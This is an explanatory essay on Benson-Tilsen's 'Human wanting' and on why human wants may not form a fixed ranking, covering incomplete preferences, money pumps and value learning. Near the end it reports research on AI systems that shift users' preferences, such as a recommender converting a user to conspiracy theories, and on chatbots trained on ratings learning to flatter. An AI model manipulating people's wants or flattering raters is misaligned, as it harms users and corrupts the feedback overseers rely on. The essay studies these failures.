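# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Human Wanting" and the Idea of Human Values as a Fixed Target

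## What the essay says about wanting

"Human wanting" is a short essay about what it means for a person to want something and how far that meaning applies to an artificial mind. Its author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is a mathematician. According to his Foresight Institute profile, he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, in June 2017 to work on the foundations of rational agency. Mother Jones (2026) reported that after seven years there he concluded that neither he nor anyone else is smart enough to solve the problem, and that he now advocates editing the genes of human embryos in the hope that smarter people will solve it.

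Benson-Tilsen finished "Human Wanting" on 22 August 2023 and posted it on his blog, on LessWrong (a discussion site for rationality and AI) and on the Alignment Forum (a sister site for technical research on AI safety). He starts from a common way of putting the safety problem, which is to ask how someone building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of thinking that people do, could make one that wants not to kill everyone and also wants to do something very useful. He then questions the word "wants". People learned it from dealing with one another, long before anyone had a theory of it, and the builder is applying it to a mind that may work quite differently. It is therefore unclear exactly what the builder is asking for.

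### Some terms from the theory of choice

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend it to pursue. Many proposals rely on value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behaviour, words or feedback, and then acts on it. The machine has to represent what it infers in some form, and the usual form comes from economics and decision theory.

Suppose Ana has a free Saturday and could hike, see a film or clear out the garage. She prefers the hike to the film and the film to the garage. Her comparisons make up a preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes, and standard theory asks two things of it. It has to be complete, which means that for any two outcomes Ana either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It also has to be transitive: if she puts the hike above the film and the film above the garage, she must put the hike above the garage.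 When both conditions hold over a finite list, it is always possible to give each outcome a number so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome, for instance

u(hike) = 3, u(film) = 2, u(garage) = 1.

That assignment is a utility function. The numbers 50, 7 and 0 would work equally well, because only their order matters as long as Ana faces no gambles. If she has to weigh a hike with a 40% chance of rain against a film she is sure to see, the gaps between the numbers matter too, and the theory needs further conditions. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), the psychologists Walasek and Brown write that models of decision-making typically assume some common currency of this sort, though both doubt that it exists.

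Benson-Tilsen never mentions utility functions or preference orderings in "Human wanting", so anyone who compares his descriptions with them is applying the essay to a theory he left out of it. He also says little there about "values", the more usual word in alignment research. Writing as tsvibt (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, he had used "values" as a loose everyday heading for a long list that included wants along with needs, yearnings, cravings, principles and life goals. He warned that the piece was closer to research notes than to exposition and that his terms might shift from essay to essay, which is a reason to be careful about using one essay to interpret another.

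### Nine marks of deep wanting

Benson-Tilsen lists nine marks of a person who wants something "in a deep sense." He states them abstractly, for a want he calls X, but they are easier to judge with an example, such as a mother who wants her son to thrive.

Some of the marks concern achieving what is wanted. The son has a good chance of thriving, and if he doesn't, it's because it was difficult or would have required too great a sacrifice. If the mother can't bring it about as she is, she looks for ways to become someone who can. For example, if the boy turns out to be deaf, she learns to sign. When other people's interests conflict with his, as when a school would rather not take him, she stands up for him.

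Others concern what she takes the goal to be. "Thrive" is vague, but she interprets it sensibly, as a friend who heard her say it would. She doesn't push it to an extreme where it stops being good, so she wouldn't have the boy tutored fourteen hours a day to help him flourish. She is also sincere, and wouldn't replace his thriving with some project of her own at the last minute.

Another mark is that the mother uses any new knowledge or skill for her son's benefit, without wrecking his chances or harming the other things people care about. If she trains as a lawyer, she uses the training to help him and doesn't become a menace to other people's children. We take it for granted that a human parent's love will still guide her as she becomes more capable. This is probably the hardest mark for an AGI to meet. On his blog, Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2023) defines novelty as understanding that is new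 to a mind and does not readily correspond to anything already in it. He argues that people want AGI precisely for such understanding, and that nobody knows how novelty and control are related within a mind.

The last two marks are that all of this stays true of the mother as she learns, reflects and changes her mind about deep matters, and that she wants it to stay true. If a new career or creed began to weaken her care for the boy, she would notice and correct that.

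Benson-Tilsen adds to these nine that wanting is "specifiable", meaning that a person can at least sometimes choose to want X, or even choose that another person will want it.

The word "want" also has a much thinner sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps reaching that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A good chess program wants to win in this sense. The thin sense covers the features of human wanting that concern achieving a goal, and little else. It leaves out interpreting the goal sensibly, stopping short of extremes, sparing what other people care about, and monitoring changes to oneself. People who ask for an AGI that "wants" not to kill everyone are hoping for these missing features.

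### Five claims inside an ordinary word

Benson-Tilsen thinks that anyone who uses the concept takes on some commitments along with it. He lists five:

- All the marks apply to the way the agent in question wants.
- The marks can all exist together in one mind.
- Someone can specify what the agent wants.
- This sort of wanting is what is going on in human beings when we say that they want things.
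- Wanting is a real unit ("a Thing", with a capital), so that closer study will turn up more and more internal structure and will not find the idea falling apart.

He calls these claims dubious for humans and more dubious for other minds, but he doesn't explain why claim by claim.

The third claim is easy to misread, because only a few lines earlier Benson-Tilsen writes flatly that wanting is specifiable. The two passages fit together if the earlier one describes what the everyday concept assumes and the later one questions it. His example of specifying is a person choosing what they, or someone else, will want. The claim is therefore about setting the aim of one mind, not about writing out in full everything that humanity cares about. Doubt about the first task does carry over to the second in practice, because a complete description of human values would be of little use to a builder who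 could not make a machine want what it described.

### Thirty-eight ways in which wants vary

The longest part of the essay lists thirty-eight dimensions along which human wants differ. Its examples range from wanting to get out of wet socks to wanting a thriving intergalactic civilization. The list supplies some of the reasons for doubt that the five claims lacked. For example, it includes a craving for chocolate, which ordinarily counts as a want, yet hardly anyone negotiates or becomes a different sort of person to satisfy it, or guards it against erosion. If such wants are typical, the nine marks describe a special case of wanting.

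Eight of the dimensions bear most directly on whether human wants could serve as a fixed target for a machine.

A want is partial when it leaves some comparisons undecided. Benson-Tilsen's example is that someone can want to listen to Shostakovich without having any preference about what happens in the Andromeda galaxy next century. He contrasts this with wants he calls "supposedly complete", such as the greatest good for the greatest number.

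Wants can also be inconsistent, meaning that no possible world satisfies them all. One of Benson-Tilsen's examples, almost a joke, is wanting to have the very highest status and also to spend time with people of higher status. In a more serious example, a person wants to live among beings who choose with complete freedom, but also wants a guarantee that nobody anywhere commits torture. Neither of these two wants looks like a mistake that a little reflection would correct.

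An inexplicit want is one that a person has but can't put into words, like a gut feeling against walking down a certain alley. Benson-Tilsen lists it alongside wants that are merely implicit. For example, someone who wants to paint three rows of five apples wants to paint fifteen apples, even if they haven't done the sum. We can calculate the fifteen from what the painter said, but we couldn't work out the reason for avoiding the alley from anything the walker could say. The same entry also covers wants that people hide from themselves or others, such as the plans of a rebel under a regime that persecutes rebels.

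Benson-Tilsen calls a want "proleptic" when the person does not yet clearly grasp its object. His example is liking a subculture without a clear idea of what a subculture is, who belongs to this one, or what to do about liking it. The mother's want is partly proleptic too. She may hope that her son finds his calling years before either of them knows what it would be, and her hope is real even then.

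Some wants are about mental processes. A person may want to consider all sides of a question or avoid rationalizing, whatever conclusion they reach. Benson-Tilsen uses the term process values for similar wants in politics, which are about how decisions are made rather than which outcome results. For example, someone might favour a parliamentary system so that the budget will go to some good purpose nobody has named yet. A few of these wants even apply to themselves. He describes someone who would rather not coerce himself into being kind, because the part of him that does the coercing is unkind.

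People also have wants about their other wants. They want an appetite for healthy food, or want to be rid of their appetite for social media. They want to want what their friends want, or what a leader would like them to want. So a person can disown a want while still having it. Someone who avoids company but wishes he didn't has two conflicting wants, and watching him stay at home would reveal only one of them.

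In Benson-Tilsen's sense, a want is provisional when a mind ought to treat it as open to revision, even if it is never revised. He lists separately whether the person actually treats it that way and whether it is open to correction from outside. These three properties don't always occur together. For example, a fanatic treats a want as final when he ought to treat it as open to revision, and he may accept correction only from his leader.

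The last item on the list is ontological crises, changes in a person's view of the world in which the things a want was about disappear or are redefined. Benson-Tilsen thinks some wants should survive such changes. For example, people should still care about consciousness after discovering that minds can run on silicon as well as on neurons. Other wants do not survive. He writes that the process of building shared values that people used to call God has died, with little to replace it.

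The remaining thirty entries cover such things as a want's scope, stability and origin, and some describe how people pursue what they want. The most vivid entry considers the different means a player might use to win a game of chess. He might look for the soundest moves, but he might also bribe his opponent, sedate him, hack the computer that records the result, or take over the planet and force the judges to declare him the winner. The phrase "wants to win" describes him in every case. Another entry distinguishes people who move from one pursuit to the next, such as food and then shelter, from people in whom a single want has taken over everything.

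Benson-Tilsen drew up the list from familiarity with human life, without experiments, and he doesn't estimate how common any kind of want is. The entries overlap, and some concern what a want is about while others concern where it came from or how well someone pursues it. Many have a reassuring end as well as an awkward one. For example, his stable wants include caring about a child forever, no matter what, and the conviction that cruelty is never good. The list is good evidence that human wants vary widely, but it can't establish whether the wants that matter most to people are at the awkward end.

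### Two roles for human wanting

Benson-Tilsen uses human wanting in two ways in alignment. The first is as a source of conjectures. Because people know human wanting well, it suggests concepts that might help in describing and designing an AGI, but he insists that these remain hypotheses until someone has analysed them further. For example, if a tutoring system reliably raises a boy's marks and works around every obstacle to his lessons, an onlooker might say that it wants him to do well, and then expect it to ease off when he is exhausted. That would be a fair inference about a human tutor, but it may be false of the machine, because the desirable properties that accompany a human want need not accompany the same behaviour in a mind with another design. In a companion piece on tsvibt, he presents this point as a dilemma. If human-level AI works internally as people do, its abilities could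 grow very fast, since such minds would be easy to scale up on computers. If it works differently, we can't rely on our familiarity with human minds to work out what it is trying to do.

Besides supplying ideas about machines, the variety of human wants has a second role as a list of things a machine must cope with, because an aligned AGI is supposed to help bring about what humanity wants. Human wanting is then half of a combined system of AGI and human, and the system has to accommodate it as it is, which means proleptic, ambiguous, inexplicit, and often about processes. Human wanting is also provisional, and from this Benson-Tilsen draws his one firm demand, that every part of the AGI be open to correction.

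Benson-Tilsen writes that, in general, that variety is no argument against using some other idea of wanting. He says both the familiar ideas and more theoretical ones might prove useful starting points for creating capable minds whose effects people can specify. A utility function could be one of those theoretical ideas. The essay doesn't rule it out as a tool for describing or building an AGI, even if no human has one.

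Benson-Tilsen calls human wanting provisional, and he calls it dubious that someone can specify what an agent wants. He never states that machines cannot learn human values or that nobody could specify them. That stronger thesis is an inference from his remarks on provisionality and specification and from his other essays. He also does not claim that every human want is unstable or obscure, argue that an AGI should want things the way people do, or offer a design for one that is open to correction.

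## Why human wants do not form a fixed ranking

Someone who denies that human wants form a fixed ranking may mean that wants change over time, that people are unsure what they want, that wants leave some outcomes unranked, or that wants are provisional. *Human wanting* has separate entries for changing, ambiguous, partial and provisional wants. These claims differ in how hard they make it to write down a person's wants once and for all.

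If Ana prefers the hike for her free Saturday at thirty and the film at sixty, her wants have changed, but a ranking with a date attached describes her correctly at both ages. Someone would still have to decide whether to serve her earlier or later wants. If she can't tell today which she would enjoy more, an observer can assign each possible ranking a probability, perhaps 70% to the one with the hike on top, and adjust the probabilities as she gives hints. This assumes she has a ranking that nobody has found yet. If she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good, her ranking has a gap, and there is nothing to find. Ana could also have a complete ranking, know it perfectly and keep it for life, and it might still be provisional, because "provisional" describes how she ought to hold it.

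### Options that people cannot rank

A gap is easy to mistake for indifference because the person prefers neither option in both cases. The philosopher Elliott Thornley tells them apart in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case they have a gap. The Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) applies the same test with a small rise in salary. It also gives medical examples, such as the choice between continuing chemotherapy that is unlikely to work and dying comfortably in a hospice. Slightly better food at the hospice would not settle that choice for many patients.

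It's tempting to handle a gap by giving the egg and the album the same number. But the person can't rank the album against the egg with the extra dollar either, so those two would need the same number as well:

u(egg) = u(album) = u(egg + $1).

That is wrong, because the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. Representing these preferences takes at least two utility functions. Suppose one function scores the options for money (egg 1,000, egg with a dollar 1,001, album 0) and the other for sentiment (0, 0 and 10), and one option counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both. The egg with the dollar then ranks above the egg alone, and the album remains unranked against either. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a general result of this kind, usually with infinitely many functions. It also quotes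 the economist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and hard to accept even as an ideal.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and they conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. Ordinary choices tend to hide this incompleteness, because a person who has to choose will choose something. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people whose comparisons developers use to align AI systems generally have to pick one of two options and can't answer that the two are incomparable.

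Still, a ranking with gaps can be as fixed as one without them. If gaps were the only difficulty, a builder could record them along with the rest of the ranking.

### What makes a want provisional

Benson-Tilsen worked out the idea of provisionality in March 2023, five months before he finished "Human wanting". He applied it to any element of a mind, including beliefs, concepts and wants.

Calling an element provisional is a claim about how a mind ought to treat it, not a prediction that it will be revised. A driver who wears a seat belt for forty years without a crash was still right to wear it. Similarly, the mother who wants her son to thrive may be right to keep her idea of thriving open even if she never finds a reason to change it. This makes the claim hard to refute by observation, since a survey showing that people's wants barely change over decades wouldn't disprove it. Examples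 of people changing their minds can't prove it either. Benson-Tilsen counts a revision only as a sign that the element was probably provisional beforehand. The case has to rest on reasons for holding wants open, and he gives several.

Uncertainty is the simplest reason human wants do not form a fixed ranking. If evidence might change how much weight a belief or decision deserves, a mind should expect to adjust that weight. Another reason is that some wants are inexplicit. A walker who avoids an alley without knowing why can't yet weigh that feeling against the time the alley would save. Once she realizes that the bad lighting bothers her, she can weigh the two, and the want may change. Contradictions also leave wants open to change, because a person with two conflicting beliefs has to treat at least one of them as needing revision.

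People have to apply their wants in situations that nobody had in mind when those wants formed. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of mathematicians, who kept broadening the concept of a function while retaining much of its character, such as the fact that one function can be applied after another. Wants can be broadened in the same way. People whose desire for privacy formed around doors and sealed letters have to work out what it requires of a company that stores their DNA.

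Benson-Tilsen's most unusual reason is that some things grow along with the mind that understands them. A mind can't approach a full understanding of itself as it might of a fixed object, such as a clock, because each thing it learns about itself adds to what there is to understand. He calls an element "essentially provisional" when it is provisional by its nature, and so would remain provisional in all or nearly all possible worlds, however much anyone clarified or corrected it. A mind's understanding of itself is his clearest case. He adds that all elements are essentially provisional to some extent, because they get their meaning from the rest of the mind.

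That last step needs a further premise. A want can be slightly provisional and still be safe to rely on. For example, a parent's wish that nobody torture her child may take on new implications as she learns more, but it's hard to see what would justify giving it up. Benson-Tilsen says that scientific progress makes some things less provisional, though he doubts that anything is entirely non-provisional. "Human wanting" says only that human wanting is provisional. To conclude that no amount of study could complete the ranking, one has to add that important wants are essentially provisional, and to a degree that matters. This is most plausible for wants that involve the person's own mind, such as wanting to be honest with oneself or to live well.

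The philosopher Agnes Callard reaches a related view in *Aspiration* (2018), a book about how people come to have new values. Someone who takes up classical music in the hope of learning to love it only partly grasps her reason for doing so. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, the word that Benson-Tilsen uses for wants of this kind. She says that one side of the reason makes sense to the person as she is now, while only the person she will become can fully see the other. Some philosophers doubt that these cases require a special sort of reason. Even if they don't, a beginner can't rank in any detail the pleasures that a trained listener gets from music.

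### Wanting a parliament

Some wants do not fix a ranking even when the person understands them fairly well. In the later essay *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt returns to one of the process values in "Human wanting", the wish for a parliamentary system. People with this wish want the members of their society to discuss problems, hear different perspectives, try to persuade one another and negotiate plans they can all follow, under rules about who may speak and who controls which decisions. They want this for questions that haven't come up yet as well as for present ones.

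If parliament has ten bills to pass or reject, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results, and a citizen could in principle rank them all. But her ranking would leave out a bill about a technology that nobody has imagined, and the words in which members will debate it. Even for the bills she knows about, she may hope that the debate will change her mind, and a ranking made today would not capture that.

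Benson-Tilsen concedes that someone could look at what parliament decided and construct a ranking of possible worlds afterwards, though they would also have to construct a language for describing those worlds. To get the ranking in advance, he says, they might have to run a simulation equivalent to the real proceedings. A summary of the members' present opinions wouldn't be enough, because speeches persuade people and negotiations produce compromises that no party began with.

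He also argues that a want of this kind can last only if it extends to whatever is new. A parliament may seem able to deal with anything its members bring before it, but if it can't understand a technology powerful enough to shift control elsewhere, whoever does understand it can take over. The new thing might also be a way of thinking, which is harder to regulate than a machine because the police would have to understand it well enough to recognize it. This is a sound point about what a want needs to survive, but people may still value a procedure that fails to adapt, and lose it as a result.

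### Where new wants might come from

In 2022, Benson-Tilsen proposed an explanation of how people acquire many of their values. If correct, it gives another reason to doubt that people already have a complete ranking of their wants. Newborns have reflexes, hunger and a few built-in interests, but few of the aims that adults have. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a person looks back at her behaviour and asks, in effect, what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve. She then adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it more deliberately, which gives her more behaviour to interpret. People also interpret the behaviour of parents and leaders this way and adopt the goals they infer. He named this the FIAT hypothesis, for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos" ("telos" is Greek for an end or purpose). The purpose is fictitious because the earlier behaviour may not have had one.

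Benson-Tilsen gives the foot-in-the-door effect as one example. People are much more likely to agree to put a big, ugly sign in their front yard if someone has previously asked them to display a small one with a similar message. On the FIAT account, they notice that they have already taken a step for the cause and conclude that it matters to them. Benson-Tilsen admits that the evidence is mixed, since people sometimes feel free to act against a purpose after doing a good deed for it.

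Another example is the fear of snakes. Infants take a special interest in snakes but don't clearly fear them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they do. A growing child might notice her own interest, infer that snakes are important, and guess that this is because they are dangerous. But Benson-Tilsen asks why she wouldn't infer that snakes are good to eat, or that human faces, which also fascinate infants, are a threat. He doesn't specify how people choose among these interpretations.

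If Benson-Tilsen is right, there may be no fact about which goal the child has before she settles on an interpretation, and closer observation of her behaviour wouldn't reveal one. But his hypothesis, FIAT, supports that conclusion only weakly. He says it may be presumptuous to call it a hypothesis at all, because it overlaps with so many other explanations and it isn't obvious how its predictions would differ. He does suggest one contrast, with signalling, where people act as though they hold a value in order to impress others. FIAT strongly predicts that they will keep acting on the value when nobody is watching, while signalling predicts this only weakly.

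One reader of the essay looked for a counterexample in complex behaviour aimed at a goal that people couldn't have inferred from their own past. The reader considered courtship, since nobody has a record of it the first time, but saw that imitation would explain it well. A young person notices that everyone else seems very keen on courtship and infers that he must be too. A defender of the hypothesis thought people might still be able to infer the goal from their own behaviour. Someone might feel good around another person, seek out their company, and gradually conclude that they want to be with them. The defender admitted that this explanation was poor as it stood, and the exchange produced no clear test.

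Another reader complained that people on LessWrong think "way too much in terms of goals". This reader described someone who moves easily from "you should not do X to me" to "I should not do X to you", later turns the habit into an explicit principle, and then finds that it explains why lying and stealing are wrong. She looks for difficult cases and refines the wording, much as a scientist would refine a theory. She never needs to work out what her past behaviour was aimed at. The objection counts against FIAT as a general account of values, but the story illustrates a provisional value well.

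Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a less ambitious account of how preferences form, and suggest modelling a decision in three stages. For example, someone might be choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a richer one without political freedom. She first judges each country by separate values, such as freedom and security. She then weighs those judgements against each other where she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. On this view, she constructs the preference from her reasons in a particular situation and may construct it differently in another. This account is enough to make a permanent ranking doubtful, even without FIAT.

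### Do inconsistent wants lead to losses?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, gives a version of a well-known argument that a capable agent had better have a consistent ranking anyway. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He is back to the mushroom slice, a cent poorer, and would make the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off overall.

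An agent can also lose out by trading at inconsistent rates. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent which doesn't waste what it values must behave as though it gave everything a consistent value.

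These examples are convincing about circular preferences and trades at clashing rates, but not about gaps, where someone can't rank two options. Suppose Dana has a Fabergé egg and $100 in cash, and can't rank the egg against her wedding album. Someone offers her the album for the egg, and she accepts. They then offer to return the egg for the album and one dollar. If she accepts that too, she has the egg and $99, which is worse than what she began with. But her preferences don't force her to accept. Thornley points out that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with $100, so she refuses the egg with $99 and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any preference, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

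The policy protects her from every money pump that exploits gaps in her preferences, provided that the preferences she does have are transitive and that she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves similar results for a more general rule, including cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of the opposite view, that rationality requires completeness. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes agents won't use a policy like Dana's, and notes that his arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

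Avoiding a sure loss isn't the same as doing as well as possible, however. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with each able to veto a change of topping. They give their tastes these scores:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David have gaps in their preferences. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gives up his veto, the pizza can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, and each gains one point. They may have to give up the vetoes only some of the time, at random, so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has a reason to fill them in.

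They present this as an intuitive argument and list several problems with it. One is that John and David ignore the future while trading but plan for it when they make the agreement. Petersen disputes the conclusion and shows that under his rule some gaps remain no matter how many choices the agent faces. Gaps may cause other problems, though. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with incomplete preferences can't both stay transitive and obey the very plausible rule that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. If he's right, these agents are exposed to money pumps after all.

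So an ideally rational agent might have no gaps in its ranking, but that wouldn't tell us how an actual person ranks things. Yudkowsky notes that there are at least six consistent ways to order three pizza toppings, and that his argument favours none of them. John and David can complete their preferences by bargaining because they already know how much they like each option, but someone who only half understands their own wants doesn't have that knowledge to bargain with.

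Money pumps are also a weak argument against changing one's mind, because they exploit preferences that stay the same throughout the trades. Benson-Tilsen uses them to support his own view. He says that an agent that notices someone is pumping it for money should try to revise whatever is causing the behaviour, which is a good reason to call those parts of its mind provisional.

### A ranking that arrives too late

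Benson-Tilsen concedes that someone could recover a ranking from parliament's decisions afterwards. A defender of rankings could also use this to argue that the ranking existed all along, and that Benson-Tilsen has shown only that it was hard to see.

But a ranking is so easy to construct afterwards that finding one shows little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by assigning apples a higher value than oranges. Another assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. It fits just as well, but it doesn't help predict what the person will buy tomorrow. Likewise, a historian in 2080 could list everything parliament had decided and rank that course of events first, but the list, though accurate, would be no use to anyone who had to act before the votes.

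Simulating the parliament's debate would produce the ranking sooner, if anyone could do it. But the simulated members would have to argue and change their minds as real ones do, so anyone who relied on the simulation would still be leaving the decision to a parliament.

The defender's best reply is to rank whole histories instead of results. A history gets the value 1 if parliament made its laws by the proper procedure, and 0 if it didn't. This is a utility function, so it would be too strong to claim that people who value procedures have no ranking. But it gives the same value to every budget that parliament might properly pass, so nobody can use it to choose a budget before parliament has voted. It also depends on what counts as a parliament and a proper procedure, which is clear enough for a familiar elected assembly but much less clear if most of the members' speeches come from machines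 that can predict which words will sway each listener. The people who value parliament would then have to decide whether that was still what they wanted.

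## What follows for machines that learn human values

A machine can begin to serve someone without a complete ranking of their wants, as long as it can make reasonable guesses. In the usual form of value learning, it assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate preferences. After each choice the person makes, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The new odds between two candidates are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the choice's probability under the first candidate to its probability under the second.

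### Learning one person's taste in music

Among the changing wants in *Human wanting* is falling in and out of love with techno music. Suppose a machine plans Ana's evenings out and considers two candidates. A techno lover picks techno 80% of the time and jazz 20%, and a jazz lover does the reverse. The machine starts with even odds. Each techno evening multiplies the odds that Ana is a techno lover by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each jazz evening divides them by 4. After eight techno evenings and two jazz evenings, the odds are

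4⁸ ÷ 4² = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1.

If Ana's taste then reverses, she will pick jazz about eight times in the next ten evenings. That divides the odds by 4⁶ and brings them back to even, so after ten evenings in which she preferred jazz, the machine still rates the two preferences as equally likely. The delay grows with the length of the record. If she had loved techno for a hundred evenings, the machine would need about a hundred more to get back to even odds, because it treats θ as fixed and gives old evidence the same weight as new.

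Letting θ drift fixes this. Suppose the machine assigns a 5% chance to Ana's taste flipping between one evening and the next. However long she has loved techno, the machine can then assign at most a 95% probability (odds of 19 to 1) to her still loving it before she chooses. Two jazz evenings in a row bring the odds to about even, and a third makes them about 4 to 1 for jazz. A steady techno lover picks jazz on two given evenings 4% of the time, so the machine will sometimes overreact. This is a minor drawback, so change alone is not a serious obstacle to value learning.

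A want is harder for a machine to learn when it isn't among the candidates the machine compares. Suppose Ana has stopped caring much about the music and goes wherever a certain group of friends is going. Over a hundred evenings she hears techno 53 times and jazz 47 times. A machine that assumes a fixed taste would calculate odds of 4⁵³ ÷ 4⁴⁷, which is again 4,096 to 1, in favour of a techno lover. But a techno lover would have picked techno about 80 times. The odds only compare the two candidates with each other, and both are wrong. A machine that allows for drift would infer that her taste keeps flipping. Neither machine would infer that she wants to be with her friends, so neither would suggest inviting them to dinner.

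A better machine could detect that both candidates predict badly, but it couldn't identify what was missing from that alone. Ana can't tell it either if her want is proleptic, so that she hardly grasps its object herself. The designer might instead start with a list of every possible preference, but then too many candidates would fit.

### Describing values and setting them

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't single out the plausible account of a person's preferences from others that fit the same behaviour. One of these other accounts is that the person acts anti-rationally, trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

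A standard model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, makes it easy to see why. It gives each option c a probability that depends on its utility U(c) and on a number β for how reliably the person picks what she likes:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c)).

Suppose techno has a utility of 1 for Ana and jazz has 0, with β = 1.39. The options get weights of about 4 and 1, so she picks techno 80% of the time. Now suppose instead that she hates techno, with a utility of −1, and that β is −1.39, so she tends to pick what she likes least. The two minus signs cancel and the weights are the same, so observing her choices over any number of evenings can't show which account is right. The second account is also not much more complicated than the first.

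Nobody would believe that Ana hates techno and always picks the worse option, but ruling that out requires an assumption about how people make mistakes, and we can't get that assumption from her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of known biases would be enough, because it might leave some out. They favour models in which people choose about as well as their limited time and attention allow. Such models would exclude the Ana who hates techno, since always picking the worse option saves no effort. Value learning is therefore still possible, but it depends on a theory of human error, and provisional wants make such a theory harder to write. Someone who is bored at her first ten classical concerts and keeps going may be mistaken about her tastes, or she may be acquiring a new one.

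In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022), Benson-Tilsen cites Armstrong and Mindermann's paper but makes a different point. He places their work under descriptive values, which are values that someone attributes to an agent to make sense of what it does. A good description is enough for helping the agent, because the helper can work toward the same outcomes. It may not be enough for choosing what the agent values. For example, a naturalist may know what a wolf wants well enough to lead it to food without knowing how to raise a wolf that guards sheep. Choosing an agent's values requires knowing what gave it the values it has, whether it would keep them if it rewrote itself, and what change to its workings or upbringing would have given it different ones.

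With the textbook agent, we get both kinds of knowledge at once. It has a separate utility function and picks the actions it expects to score highest, so changing the function changes the world it tries to produce. Benson-Tilsen points out that people have no such separate function. Even the textbook agent is less simple than it looks, because its function scores outcomes using an understanding of the world that the agent had to acquire, and acquiring understanding can change an agent's values.

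Benson-Tilsen's argument implies that a builder has two jobs. The first is value learning, which at best produces a description of the person. The second is making the machine act in the direction described. He doesn't conclude that machines can't learn what people want.

### When the machine changes what people want

The music example also assumed that the machine only observes the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, θ stands for everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions, and the machine's actions can change it. They also suppose that the machine has full information about every possible θ and how each one arises, so it has nothing left to infer, but it still has to select which θ to use to evaluate its own actions.

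In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but if he does he will become a believer and want more. One natural rule is to judge each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The first exposure then scores −100 and each later one +100, so three exposures total

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

and a machine that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that systems which learn to recommend content by maximizing clicks over time come close to following this rule.

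Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a believer when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and convert him again if he has second thoughts. The rule can also make people miserable. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A machine that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Judging by final preferences is worse, because it permits any influence that leaves the person content. The authors compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate an answer after they have read it, so the training can reward an answer for flattering them.

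Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and each one either permits influence that people might object to or lets the machine do almost nothing. Under their own most careful rule, the machine may act in a given way only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer that to its doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition, so the machine must do nothing.

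These are toy examples with invented numbers. They prove that each rule can fail, but not that it often would, and Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants change. Their model also has no direct way to express a want about how one's wants should change, such as being willing to change one's mind after a good argument but not after a month of slanted videos. "Human wanting" puts such wants near the centre of its account. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding them to the model. This would help with someone whose views about persuasion stay the same, but perhaps not with Bob, who as a believer may well approve of how he came to believe.

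### A standard for the role

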